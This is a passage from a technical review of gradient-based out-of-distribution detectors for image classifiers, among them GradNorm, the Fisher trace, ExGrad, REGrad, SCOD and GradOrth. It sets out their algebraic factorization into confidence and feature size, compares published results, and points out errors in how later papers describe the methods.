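| 0.3 on one class, the rest spread evenly | 0.60 | 1.40 |
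| 0.5 on each of two classes | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Whenever only one class has a probability above 1/C, the logit gradient norms for the uniform target and the predicted class add up to 2 − 2/C, so they carry the same information with opposite signs. They disagree when the network splits most of its probability between a few classes, such as two similar breeds of dog. The uniform target then gives almost the largest norm possible, so GradNorm scores the image as familiar. The predicted class gives a norm halfway up its range, which is a much stronger sign that the image is unfamiliar.

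Huang and colleagues compared the uniform and predicted-class targets on an ImageNet classifier. They flipped the sign of the predicted-class score so that familiar images should score higher with either target. On SUN, a collection of scene photographs, the predicted class gave an FPR95 of about 94.8%, which is 48.35 points worse than the uniform target and close to the 95% that a random score would give. With the predicted class, the familiar images' scores varied widely and overlapped heavily with those of the OOD images.

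Uncertainty between similar classes probably explains part of the overlap. Feature size may explain more, because this network's feature vectors are larger for familiar images. Larger features raise the gradients under either target, which makes the predicted class less effective as a target for detecting unfamiliar images. Oberdiek and colleagues' norm, which also uses the predicted class, had separated digits from photographs with an AUROC of 0.98, so success with ten easily distinguished classes was a poor predictor of performance with a thousand.

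### The original results

For the main experiment, Huang and colleagues used ResNetv2-101, a 101-layer classifier that Google had trained on ImageNet. Their OOD data came from four collections: 10,000 plant and animal photographs from iNaturalist, 10,000 scenes each from SUN and Places, and 5,640 images of textures. They repeated the test with DenseNet-121, which has a different architecture. The table gives averages over the four collections. ODIN normally divides the logits by a large constant and slightly alters the image to raise the network's confidence, but Huang and colleagues left out the image alteration on ImageNet because it did not help.

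| Detector | ResNetv2-101: FPR95 | AUROC | DenseNet-121: FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.96% | 0.793 | 64.47% | 0.821 |
| ODIN | 72.99% | 0.826 | 53.18% | 0.870 |
| Energy | 71.03% | 0.827 | 51.29% | 0.873 |
| Mahalanobis | 81.69% | 0.620 | 88.93% | 0.468 |
| GradNorm | 54.70% | 0.863 | 41.00% | 0.881 |

This was a large improvement in 2021, although GradNorm on the ResNet still accepted more than half of the OOD images. GradNorm's lead is also smaller in AUROC than in FPR95, especially on DenseNet-121, where it beats the energy score by 10 points of FPR95 but by only 0.008 in AUROC, and the energy score has the higher AUROC on Places.

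GradNorm also did better on average with smaller images, but its weakness was clearer. For a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, its average FPR95 was 28.4%, against 37.2% for the best alternative. For one trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it was 56.1% against 70.6%. Much of the gain came from house numbers, textures and crops of indoor and outdoor scenes from LSUN. On Places365, a set of scene photographs, GradNorm did worse than the energy score with both networks. With the CIFAR-100 network, its AUROC there was 0.66, lower than even the maximum softmax probability, which scored 0.69.

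Huang and colleagues also tested Lee and AlRegib's detector, training it with gradients from random noise in place of real OOD data. Its average FPR95 on ImageNet was 70.15%, much worse than GradNorm's. On textures its FPR95 was 43.4%, better than GradNorm's 61.4%, perhaps because texture images resemble noise more than photographs of animals or rooms do.

### How much depends on the design

The choice of layer makes a large difference. Huang and colleagues computed the same score from each of the ResNet's four blocks of layers, from all its parameters, and from the last layer alone:

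| Parameters used | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 (nearest the image) | 73.52% | 0.764 |
| Block 2 | 74.34% | 0.766 |
| Block 3 | 71.73% | 0.781 |
| Block 4 | 65.07% | 0.851 |
| All parameters | 69.35% | 0.811 |
| Last layer | 54.70% | 0.863 |

Familiar images have larger gradients at every depth, not only in the last layer, but adding the other layers makes the detector worse. This counts against the argument that gradients are useful because they cover the whole network. It is also convenient for users, since the last layer needs very little computation. Igoe and colleagues also found that the last layer did better, by a smaller margin, on digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10, with an average AUROC of 0.906 compared with 0.892 for all parameters.

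The choice of norm matters even more. With the L2 norm, GradNorm's average FPR95 rises to 76.83% and its AUROC falls to 0.790, which is worse than the energy score and about the same as the maximum softmax probability. Using only the largest derivative gives an FPR95 of 83.56%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the L1 norm works best because it weights every dimension equally, while higher norms emphasize the largest entries. They also tried sums of the absolute derivatives raised to powers below one. A power of 0.8 came close to L1 on average, with an FPR95 of 55.80%. It was far better on textures, at 33.40% against 61.42% for L1, but clearly worse on the other three collections.

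Average performance was best at the ordinary temperature of T = 1, where T is the number that divides the logits before the softmax. T = 2 was almost as good overall and better on both scene collections. The FPR95 was about 71% at both T = 1/16 and T = 1,024. A very low temperature makes nearly every prediction look certain, which removes the differences in confidence. Huang and colleagues attribute the result at high temperatures to all predictions approaching uniform and the scores shrinking toward zero. That cannot be the whole reason, because shrinking every score by the same factor would leave the ranking unchanged. At high temperatures, the logit part of the score also becomes proportional to Σ_k |f_k − f̄|, where f̄ is the average logit, so it measures the spread of all 1,000 logits instead of the concentration of probability on a few classes.

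Huang and colleagues call GradNorm hyperparameter-free because users have nothing to tune, but they compared layers, norms and temperatures on the same four datasets used for their main result, and they recommend the version with the best average. The L2 result in particular suggests that the advantage over the energy score comes more from this version than from gradient norms in general.

The detector also performed worse on larger networks. Within one family of ImageNet classifiers, its FPR95 rose from 55.84% for a 101-layer network to 66.20% for a network of the same depth and three times the width.

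### Whether the two views contradict each other

Igoe and colleagues describe GradNorm's claim as the opposite of Lee and AlRegib's, and write that both methods measure divergence from a uniform target. But Lee and AlRegib used binary cross-entropy with an all-ones label, and this difference alone can make the two methods rank a pair of images in opposite orders.

Suppose a ten-class network gives a familiar image a logit of 10 for one class and −5 for each of the others, and gives an unfamiliar image −5 for all ten. With GradNorm's uniform target, the L1 norm of the logit gradient is 1.8 for the familiar image and 0 for the unfamiliar one. With the all-ones label, the derivative for each logit f_k has magnitude 1 − σ(f_k), where σ is the logistic function, which turns a single logit into a probability. These magnitudes sum to 8.9 for the familiar image and 9.9 for the unfamiliar one. The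 unfamiliar image has no high logit, which makes the gradient smaller under the uniform target and larger under the all-ones label.

The published measurements are therefore compatible, but the explanations are harder to reconcile. GradNorm rejects images with small gradients, so if a large gradient always meant that a network had much to learn about an image, GradNorm would be rejecting the images with the least to teach it. A gradient measures the change needed to produce a particular target, and a large change toward equal probabilities is little evidence of whether the network has the right features for the image.

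Two methods can use the same loss and still differ on whether familiar or unfamiliar inputs produce larger gradients. Chen (2025), in *Open Set Domain Adaptation with Vision-language models via Gradient-aware Separation*, applied GradNorm's loss to CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP has no final classification layer and classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each class. Chen therefore differentiated with respect to trainable vectors that replace the words "a photo of a" in those texts, and used the L2 norm. Images from unknown classes had larger gradients than images from known ones.

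Chen attributes this to the probabilities. A confident prediction involves only one class, while an uncertain one involves several, and each supposedly adds to the gradient. The algebra does not support this by itself. If a_k is the derivative of logit k with respect to the trainable vectors, the gradient is

Σ_k p_k a_k − (1/C) Σ_k a_k

which is a weighted average of the a_k minus their plain average. Spreading the weight over several classes usually brings the two averages closer together. The a_k themselves probably differ between known and unknown images, in which case the sign has to be checked again for each new model and set of parameters.

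### Later descriptions of GradNorm

Several later papers describe the method incorrectly, which matters because reversing the sign of the score turns an AUROC of 0.86 into 0.14. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) departs furthest from the original. It defines GradNorm as the L2 norm of the gradient with respect to the *input*, with the predicted class as the label, and takes a large value as a sign of OOD data. The original uses the L1 norm of the gradient with respect to the parameters, with a uniform target, and takes a large value as a sign of familiar data. The mistake is in a background appendix and does not affect the paper's main comparison, which does not include GradNorm.

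*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) describes GradNorm as the gradient of the loss with respect to the penultimate features, and states that OOD images tend to have larger norms. Huang and colleagues differentiate with respect to the weights that act on those features, and report the opposite tendency. The paper's description could have had more serious consequences because it appears in a list of detectors with their experimental settings. If the code followed the description, the resulting scores are for a different detector.

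*Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) contradicts itself about GradNorm. Its introduction states that familiar data generally have smaller parameter gradients and that this observation inspired GradNorm, but its review of related work correctly describes the norm as lower on OOD data. The first statement fits gradients computed with the predicted class as the target, which Huang and colleagues tested and rejected. They instead name ODIN as the inspiration for GradNorm.

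*Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) wrongly credits Huang and colleagues with showing that the norm detects misclassifications. Their experiments only separate ImageNet or CIFAR images from images of other classes, and do not test whether the norm identifies wrong answers on familiar data.

Other recent papers state the direction correctly, including *DAVIS* (2026), *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) and *When Should Dense Retrievers Be Updated in Evolving Corpora?* (2025). The last of these adapts gradient norms to document search.

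*Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gradnormkl*, a module that the software library pytorch-ood labels as AI-coded, explains GradNorm correctly and negates the norm so that high scores mean OOD, but its code differs from the published method in two ways. It uses all the network's parameters by default, which raised FPR95 by almost 15 points in Huang and colleagues' experiments. It also replaces the KL divergence with binary cross-entropy applied to the softmax probabilities, although its documentation gives the logit gradient as p_k − 1/C, which is not the gradient of that loss. With 1,000 classes, the code's logit gradient has an L1 norm of about 4 for a certain prediction and about 2 for an even split between two classes, while the original gives about 2 for both. The library's version still treats larger gradients as a sign of familiar inputs, but it penalizes an even split between two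 classes, which the published method barely does.

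## The view that confidence and feature size do the work

A small GradNorm score or a large Fisher trace is suspicious, but at the last layer both scores combine the confidence of the prediction with the size of the feature vector h. The network already computes these two quantities to make a prediction, so neither score requires computing a gradient.

Huang and colleagues derived this factorization for GradNorm and presented it as a strength because the score combines information from the features and the output. Igoe and colleagues used the same algebra against gradient-based detection, arguing that if a score is the product of two numbers available from an ordinary forward pass, its success is not evidence that gradients are useful. The algebra is not in dispute, and *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* includes it in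 its description of GradNorm.

### Splitting the scores into two factors

The last layer computes the logits as f = Wh + b, where the matrix W has one row per class. Raising the weight W_ki by a small amount raises logit k by h_i times that amount. The gradient of log p_y with respect to the logits is e_y − p, where e_y has a one in position y and zeros elsewhere. By the chain rule,

∇_W log p_y = (e_y − p) hᵀ

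Each entry of this matrix is the product of an entry of e_y − p and an entry of h, so the matrix's L1 norm is the product of the L1 norms of e_y − p and h. The same holds for the L2 norm.

GradNorm averages the gradient over all C labels before taking the L1 norm. The average of the vectors e_y has 1/C in every position, which gives

GradNorm = ‖h‖₁ · Σ_k |p_k − 1/C|

The Fisher trace takes the squared L2 norm for each label first. For label y it is ‖h‖₂² (1 − 2p_y + Σ_k p_k²). Weighting each label by p_y and adding up gives

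tr F = ‖h‖₂² · (1 − Σ_k p_k²)

for the weights of the last layer. (Including the biases adds 1 to ‖h‖₂².)

Igoe and colleagues also propose a score called ExGrad, which is the L1 norm of the gradient averaged over labels drawn from the model's own prediction. Since the L1 norm of e_y − p is 2(1 − p_y), ExGrad at the last layer equals 2‖h‖₁(1 − Σ_k p_k²). It has the same probability factor as the Fisher trace and differs only in how it measures the size of the features.

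The probability factor in GradNorm, Σ|p_k − 1/C|, is twice the total variation distance between the prediction and a uniform distribution, as Igoe and colleagues point out. The factor in the Fisher trace, 1 − Σp_k², is the chance that two labels drawn independently from the prediction differ. Greater confidence therefore raises GradNorm and lowers the Fisher trace. A larger feature vector raises both if the probabilities are held fixed.

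### An example with one feature

Suppose a network has one feature and three classes. With a single feature, the L1 and L2 norms of h are the same.

| Image | h | Probabilities | GradNorm | Fisher trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 12.9 | 3.94 |
| Unfamiliar, uncertain | 3 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.40 | 5.94 |
| Unfamiliar, uncertain, smaller feature | 2 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.27 | 2.64 |
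| Unfamiliar, overconfident | 5 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 6.5 | 0.99 |

GradNorm is lower for all three unfamiliar images than for the familiar one, so it ranks them correctly. The Fisher trace should be higher for unfamiliar images, and it is when h = 3. When h falls to 2, the ranking flips, although the probabilities are the same. The crossover is at about h = 2.4, where the smaller feature cancels the greater uncertainty.

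The overconfident image has the same probabilities as the familiar one, so no score based on probabilities alone can separate them. GradNorm can separate them because the overconfident image has a smaller feature, but that smaller feature also lowers the Fisher trace, which wrongly makes the image look more familiar.

In a real network the two factors are not independent, because the probabilities are computed from h. Doubling h doubles every logit (ignoring the biases), which makes the prediction more confident. In a two-class network without biases, lengthening h without changing its direction raises the Fisher trace until the predicted class has a probability of about 0.92, and lowers it after that.

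### Results on small images

Igoe and colleagues took public networks trained on MNIST digits, SVHN house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs, and tested each on images from the other two collections. This gave six pairings, with 10,000 test images from each collection. They compared seven gradient scores, each computed once over all parameters and once over the last layer, with the two probability factors on their own.

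The Fisher trace reached an average AUROC of 0.921 over all parameters and 0.919 over the last layer. ExGrad did slightly better, at 0.926 and 0.925. But the two scores that use only probabilities had the highest averages, with 0.933 for 1 − Σp_k² and 0.935 for the distance from uniform.

These gaps are small compared with the standard deviations of these scores across pairings, which range from 0.034 to 0.064. The individual results are more informative, and the table lists them for the last-layer scores, next to the probability factor that each score contains.

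| Familiar → unfamiliar | Distance from uniform | GradNorm | 1 − Σp_k² | ExGrad | Fisher trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → CIFAR-10 | 0.974 | 0.896 | 0.972 | 0.963 | 0.955 |
| MNIST → SVHN | 0.990 | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.975 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-10 → MNIST | 0.928 | 0.913 | 0.926 | 0.921 | 0.925 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.948 | 0.995 | 0.944 | 0.919 | 0.915 |
| SVHN → MNIST | 0.811 | 0.735 | 0.813 | 0.840 | 0.848 |
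| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.955 | 0.926 | 0.956 | 0.931 | 0.908 |

On four of the six pairings, multiplying by feature size makes all three scores worse. The effect is mixed on the other two. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the unfamiliar data, feature size raises GradNorm from 0.948 to 0.995 and lowers both ExGrad and the Fisher trace. With SVHN as the familiar data and MNIST as the unfamiliar data, it lowers GradNorm and raises the other two. The factorization predicts this reversal if, among images with similar probabilities, the familiar ones have larger features in the CIFAR-10 network and smaller ones in the SVHN network. Igoe and colleagues do not discuss the pattern, so this explanation is an inference from their figures.

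### Results on ImageNet

Probabilities alone are much less effective on ImageNet. Igoe and colleagues repeated the comparison on that dataset, using GradNorm's original ResNetv2-101 and its four OOD collections. They combined four probability or logit scores with ‖h‖₁, all oriented so that higher values indicate familiar inputs. The figures are average AUROCs.

| Score | Alone | Multiplied by ‖h‖₁ |
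|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.792 | 0.821 |
| Energy (sign reversed) | 0.827 | 0.879 |
| Distance from uniform | 0.816 | 0.864 (this is GradNorm) |
| Σp_k² | 0.799 | 0.748 |

Multiplying the feature norm by the energy gives a score that beats GradNorm on all four collections without computing a gradient. This is the best evidence for the claim by Igoe and colleagues that GradNorm works well because it combines features with outputs. Huang and colleagues had already found that both factors matter. The feature norm alone gave an AUROC of 0.747 and an FPR95 of 71.0%, and the probability factor alone gave 0.817 and 73.2%. Their product was clearly better on both measures. The two groups agree on what the score contains but not on whether it counts as information from gradients.

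Igoe and colleagues then tried 12 norms of h with each of the four scores. The best of the 48 combinations, energy with an L_p norm with p = 0.3, reached 0.917, higher than the 0.901 of MOS, a detector that requires special training. But they chose this combination using the same images on which they report its result, and they acknowledge that the comparison is not quite fair. Their argument doesn't depend on this figure, because energy with the L1 norm already outperforms GradNorm.

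### Why ExGrad fails on ImageNet

ExGrad was the best gradient score on small images, but on ImageNet its average AUROC was 0.694, compared with 0.799 for its probability factor alone. Igoe and colleagues say the reason is unclear but suggest it may involve ImageNet's much larger number of classes.

The factorization suggests a simpler explanation, though this is an inference. ExGrad should be larger for unfamiliar images, but familiar ImageNet images have larger features in this network, so the feature norm raises their scores relative to those of unfamiliar images. The results for individual collections support this. Feature size alone works best on SUN, where ExGrad does 0.124 worse than its probability factor. The gap is 0.115 on iNaturalist, 0.099 on textures and 0.082 on Places, roughly in line with how well feature size separates each collection from ImageNet. If this explanation is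 right, the Fisher trace should do no better on ImageNet, because it squares the feature norm, but Igoe and colleagues did not test it there.

The last row of the ImageNet table seems to contradict this. Σp_k² and the feature norm are both larger for familiar images, yet multiplying them also lowered the AUROC, from 0.799 to 0.748. That result is suspicious because Σp_k² always lies between the top probability and its square, so the product should behave much like the maximum softmax probability times the feature norm, which reached 0.821.

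The scores on the four collections (0.748, 0.787, 0.729 and 0.729) are instead almost the same as those Huang and colleagues reported for the feature norm alone (0.743, 0.787, 0.728 and 0.728). The probability factor therefore seems to have had almost no effect on the product. This could happen if the code averaged the variances p_k(1 − p_k) over the 1,000 classes instead of adding them, and then subtracted the average from 1, because the factor would then vary only between 0.999 and 1. Used alone, the factor would still rank images correctly, so the error would not show in its AUROC of 0.799.

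### Testing the feature-learning explanation

Knowing what the scores contain algebraically does not rule out Lee and AlRegib's explanation that large gradients come from a need to learn new features. Igoe and colleagues object that a gradient for one image places no constraint on the network's behavior for any other image. The network can make its prediction for that one image uniform just by adjusting its output, without learning anything about what the image contains.

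They therefore designed BatchGrad, a score that also includes one correctly labeled training image from each class:

BatchGrad = E_y ‖ ∇_θ ( log p_y(x) + Σ_i log p_i(x_i) ) ‖₁

where y comes from the model's own prediction for x, and x_i is a training image of class i. Fitting all these images at once requires a real mapping from images to classes. If gradients detect missing features, the argument goes, BatchGrad should work better over the whole network than over the last layer, because the earlier layers extract most of the features. The opposite happened. The average AUROC was 0.787 over all layers and 0.925 for the last layer.

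The test is weaker evidence than these averages suggest. The whole drop comes from the CIFAR-10 network, where the all-layer version scored 0.505 against SVHN and 0.502 against MNIST, which is no better than chance. On the other four pairings, the two versions are almost level, averaging 0.929 and 0.928. A drop confined to one network looks more like a technical failure than evidence about feature learning. For example, the gradients of the added training images may have been so large in that network that the test image hardly affected the total.

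BatchGrad also has a design problem. It adds the gradients of training images to the sum, but these are close to zero when the network has fitted those images well, so they change the sum little. Consistent with this, the last-layer version of BatchGrad is within about 0.01 of last-layer ExGrad on every pairing. Whether a change made for one image would spoil the predictions for others depends on the curvature of the loss, which a first-order gradient does not measure.

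Comparing layers across the other scores gives better evidence. Four of the seven gradient scores did better with the last layer alone, and the other three gained at most 0.011 from including the rest of the network. If unfamiliar images required new features, the layers that extract features should have contributed more.

### Whether familiar images have larger features

Feature size helps a detector only if it differs between familiar and unfamiliar images in a known direction. Familiar images plausibly produce larger features, because cross-entropy training rewards a high logit for the correct class. Each logit is the dot product of the feature vector h with a row of weights, so training pushes h to grow. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) gives this argument, but also notes that unrecognizable or adversarial images can activate a network's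 filters strongly.

Newer measurements cast doubt on the assumption that OOD inputs have smaller features. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared feature norms across a range of ImageNet classifiers and found that natural OOD images from the NINCO dataset often had larger features than ImageNet images, while artificial noise tended to have smaller ones. Müller and Hein note that the earlier evidence for smaller OOD features came mostly from simple, heavily over-trained networks.

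If unfamiliar images had larger features than familiar ones, instead of smaller, GradNorm would do worse and the Fisher trace would do better. If the overconfident unfamiliar image in the example had a feature of 12 instead of 5, its GradNorm score would be 15.5, higher than the familiar image's 12.9, so GradNorm would wrongly accept it as familiar. Its Fisher trace would be 5.7, higher than the familiar image's 3.94, so the trace would correctly flag it as unfamiliar.

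*Beyond Known Objects* (2026) combines confidence with feature size directly, without gradients, for object detection in scenes that may include kinds of objects the system was never trained to recognize. It measures feature size with a norm adjusted for how many neurons are active. Confidence rejected background well but overlooked unknown objects, while the norm responded more strongly to unknown objects but also to stray edges and fragments. The two signals complement each other in this setting, as Igoe and colleagues found on ImageNet.

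### A reply from Wang and Ji

The most direct reply comes from Wang and Ji (2024), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Networks*. They accept that gradient scores often fail to beat simple measures of the predicted probabilities, but argue that those measures mostly capture ambiguity between labels and miss the network's lack of knowledge. Their own score, REGrad, makes three changes to the usual approach:

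1. It weights each label's squared gradient norm by the square root of its probability, so that the predicted class dominates less.
2. It gives deeper layers exponentially more weight.
3. It averages the gradients over several copies of the image with slight random noise.

With networks trained on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, their results agree with those of Igoe and colleagues. Plain ExGrad and the distance from uniform are within 0.02 of each other on all six pairings, and the distance from uniform does better on five.

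On CIFAR-100, by contrast, the gradients clearly contain information that confidence does not. When Wang and Ji used a ResNet-152 trained on the dataset's 100 classes, ExGrad scored 0.800 against SVHN and 0.769 against LSUN scenes, and REGrad scored 0.881 and 0.791. The distance from uniform scored only 0.504 and 0.417.

Feature size could still be a source of the gain. Wang and Ji did not test the feature norm, alone or multiplied by a probability score, so their comparison is evidence only against the view that confidence alone explains the gain. Igoe and colleagues had already rejected that view for ImageNet. The probability scores also performed unusually poorly with Wang and Ji's network. Huang and colleagues measured 0.69 for the maximum softmax probability with a different CIFAR-100 network and a different collection of scenes.

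Wang and Ji also appear to have scored GradNorm backwards. They treat a large norm as a sign of uncertainty, the reverse of the original method, and GradNorm's AUROC is between 0.11 and 0.28 on all eight pairings. Reversing the sign would give 0.893 for CIFAR-100 against SVHN, slightly above REGrad, so their claimed large improvement over GradNorm does not hold for that pairing.

The corrected figure, however, is hard to explain by confidence and feature size alone. On this pairing the probabilities barely separate familiar from unfamiliar images, yet GradNorm is larger for the familiar ones and ExGrad is larger for the unfamiliar ones. At the last layer the same feature norm multiplies both scores, so it can hardly produce these opposite results. Unless something was wrong with the setup, earlier layers probably contributed.

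Another of their experiments suggests the same on a smaller scale. With SVHN as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, the probabilities' distance from uniform scored 0.897. A version of REGrad without the added noise scored 0.882 with the last layer alone, 0.902 with all layers weighted equally, and 0.908 with the best mixture of layers. The best mixture improved modestly on the probabilities, while the last layer alone did worse.

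### Gradients outside the argument

The factorization is exact only for the last layer. For parameters in other layers, the gradient is Jᵀ(e_y − p), where J holds the derivatives of the logits with respect to those parameters. Confidence still affects the gradient through e_y − p, but J depends on the earlier weights and on which units the image activates, so p and the size of h do not determine the gradient's norm. Experiments are needed to show whether earlier layers add useful information.

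The argument also applies only to the length of the gradient. Two images with equal probabilities and equally long feature vectors get the same last-layer norm, even if their features point in different directions. Some detectors use the gradient's direction. *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) applies principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation, to the average gradients of the classes. *GROOD* (2023) uses gradient vectors taken with respect to an artificial reference point that represents OOD data. At the last layer, p and h also determine the gradient's direction, but the direction depends on the whole feature vector, so it cannot be computed from confidence and feature size alone.

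The algebra also doesn't apply to image generators such as Glow, which don't output class probabilities. Dauncey and colleagues compare the norms of many layers in these models, and these norms don't reduce to a single pair of factors. Language models, however, predict each token with a softmax layer, so the last-layer formula holds for every token. Most of them also rescale the feature vector to a nearly constant length just before that layer, so the last-layer Fisher trace for a token depends almost entirely on confidence.

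## The view that size must be measured against the training data

A plain norm treats every direction in parameter space equally. But in a trained network, some changes to the weights would alter the prediction for almost every training image, while others would alter almost none. A familiar input can have a large gradient because its prediction depends on the same weights as the predictions for other inputs. A small gradient along a direction that barely affects predictions on training inputs may be a better sign that an input is unfamiliar or its prediction unreliable. Dauncey and colleagues used a coarse version of this idea by comparing each layer's norm with its usual value.

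### Weighting the gradient by the inverse Fisher matrix

Let F_train be the average of the per-example Fisher matrices over the training data. The weighted score for an input with gradient g is

s(x) = gᵀ(F_train + λI)⁻¹g

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. The formula takes the squared component of g along each eigenvector of F_train, divides it by that eigenvalue plus λ, and adds up the results.

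Suppose a two-parameter model has F_train = diag(100, 1) and λ = 0. Training gradients then have a typical size of 10 in the first direction and 1 in the second. The gradient (3, 0) scores 9/100 = 0.09. The gradient (0, 1) is a third as long but scores 1, about 11 times as high.

Neither gradient is unusual. With λ = 0 and labels drawn from the model's own predictions, the average score over the training data is the trace of F_train⁻¹F_train, which equals the number of parameters. Each direction contributes 1 on average, so (0, 1) is typical for its direction. The gradient (0, 3) is as long as (3, 0) but scores 9, which is suspicious.

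With the weighting, the analogy with linear regression also holds. In the earlier example, a line was fitted to points at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a new point at x = 0 gave a small gradient although it lay outside the training range. The table gives the weighted scores for the same error of 5 at three positions. The scores use the Fisher matrix summed over the four training points, with a noise variance of 1.

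| Position of new point | Gradient norm | Weighted score | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 5 | 37.5 | 0.60 |
| x = 2.5 | 13 | 6.25 | 0.20 |
| x = 10 | 50 | 287.5 | 0.92 |

The weighted score ranks the points as leverage does, while the plain norm puts x = 0 last.

In a deep network, λ matters much more than it does here. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and the Fisher matrix for one image has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues, so F_train has at most 450,000. The ResNet-18 that Wu and colleagues use has 11.17 million parameters. F_train therefore has an eigenvalue of zero in at least 10.7 million directions, and λ alone determines how heavily the score penalizes a gradient along them.

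### Fisher kernels, the score test and the Laplace approximation

The formula is older than its use in deep learning. Jaakkola and Haussler (1998), in *Exploiting Generative Models in Discriminative Classifiers*, introduced the Fisher kernel, which measures the similarity of two inputs as

K(x, x′) = g(x)ᵀF⁻¹g(x′)

where g is the gradient of the log-likelihood under a generative model. Two inputs count as similar if they would change the model in the same way. With λ = 0, the weighted score is K(x, x), the squared length of a single input's gradient in this geometry. Jaakkola and Haussler wanted better features for classifiers and were not looking for anomalies.

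Unlike the plain norm, the kernel does not depend on how the parameters are scaled. Rescaling a parameter changes its squared gradient and its entry in F by the same factor, so the factors cancel. Adding λI breaks this cancellation because it adds the same λ to every parameter's entry, whatever the parameter's units.

Statisticians know the same expression as the score test, which C. R. Rao proposed in 1948. It checks whether data are compatible with particular parameter values, without refitting the model. In large samples from a correct model, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the threshold for rejection. By analogy, one could test whether a new input could have come from the trained model. But the chi-squared threshold does not apply there, because one image is a sample of one and the network has millions of parameters. Researchers have to set a threshold from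 held-out familiar data instead. The test also needs an observed outcome. A generative model can use the image itself, but a classifier has no label at test time.

A third route starts from uncertainty about the parameters. The Laplace approximation describes that uncertainty with a normal distribution centered on the trained values, whose covariance is roughly (N·F_train + λI)⁻¹ for N training examples. If j is the gradient of one of the network's outputs, the variance of that output is approximately

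jᵀ(N·F_train + λI)⁻¹j

The training data tightly constrain a model's parameters in directions that strongly affect its predictions on those data. Directions that don't affect those predictions remain unconstrained, so a prediction on a new input that depends on them is partly a guess.

The Laplace version uses the gradient of an output, while the weighted score uses the gradient of a loss, so they can treat confident mistakes differently. When a model confidently predicts a class, the gradient of that class's log-probability is close to zero, and dividing by a training-set matrix usually does not make it large. The gradient of a logit does not shrink with confidence in this way. If a cat-versus-dog classifier confidently calls an airplane a cat, the airplane can therefore have a large logit variance and a small weighted loss gradient.

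### Making the score affordable

Nobody can invert an 11-million-by-11-million matrix, but the score needs only the directions that the training data use most. Let u₁ to u_k be the k leading eigenvectors of F_train, with eigenvalues μ₁ to μ_k, and treat the remaining eigenvalues as zero. The score becomes

s(x) ≈ (1/λ) · [ ‖g‖² − Σ_i μ_i/(μ_i + λ) · (u_iᵀg)² ]

This is the plain squared norm minus most of the part that lies in well-used directions. With k = 0, it equals the plain norm up to a constant.

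Finding the leading eigenvectors still takes a lot of computation. *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) uses a matrix sketch. The method, SCOD, multiplies the Fisher matrix by a modest number of random vectors, processing the training data piece by piece, and recovers the leading eigenvectors from the products. For a new input, it estimates how much the predicted distribution would change under parameter changes that the training data do not constrain. The estimate is tr(F(x)Σ), where Σ is the covariance of those changes. If Σ had the same variance in every direction, the estimate would be proportional to the plain Fisher trace.

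Sharma and colleagues report that SCOD detects unfamiliar inputs as well as or better than existing methods, with less computation, on both regression and classification. SCOD still has to store k vectors, each with one entry per parameter. For a ResNet-50 with 25.56 million parameters, 100 vectors take about 10 gigabytes at 32-bit precision.

Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024) reduce this memory in *Sketched Lanczos Uncertainty Score*. The Lanczos algorithm finds leading eigenvectors by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Fisher matrix, which takes only forward and backward passes through the network. The usual version stores every full-length vector so that it can keep them orthogonal. Miani and colleagues instead compress each vector with a random projection as soon as the algorithm produces it, then orthogonalize the compressed vectors. Memory then grows only with the logarithm of the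 number of parameters, and they report better detection than existing methods using the same amount of memory.

Both claims rest on comparisons with other ways of estimating uncertainty. Setting k = 0 in the formula would test the view more directly, by showing how much the training directions add.

### Weighting at the last layer

At the last layer, the weighted score splits into two factors much as the plain norms do. Suppose that F_train is approximately the Kronecker product of two smaller matrices (the approximation behind KFAC). One matrix, A, is the average of diag(p) − ppᵀ over the training data, and the other, H, is the average of hhᵀ. With λ = 0, the score for label y is then

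(e_y − p)ᵀA⁺(e_y − p) · hᵀH⁻¹h

where A⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, needed because A has one zero eigenvalue. The squared length of the features, ‖h‖², has become hᵀH⁻¹h, which is a Mahalanobis distance from zero.

Measuring size against the training data could correct the weakness that probably hurt ExGrad on ImageNet, where familiar images had larger features. For example, if H = diag(100, 1), a familiar image might have the feature vector (10, 1) and an unfamiliar one (2, 2), with the same probabilities. Their squared lengths are 101 and 8, so the Fisher trace is much higher for the familiar image. Weighting by the inverse of H changes these values to 2 and 4.04, so the unfamiliar image correctly scores higher. But this correction comes entirely from H, a statistic of the training features that can be computed without a gradient.

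### GradOrth

Behpour, Doan and colleagues, in *GradOrth* (2023), start from GradNorm and add information about the training features. Their method has four steps:

1. Pass a few training images per class through the network (ten for ImageNet, five for CIFAR) and collect the vectors that enter the last layer.
2. Apply singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the main directions of these vectors, and keep enough directions to hold 97% of their total squared length.
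3. For a test image, compute GradNorm's last-layer gradient and project it onto those directions.
4. Take the L2 norm of the projection and treat a small value as a sign of an unfamiliar image.

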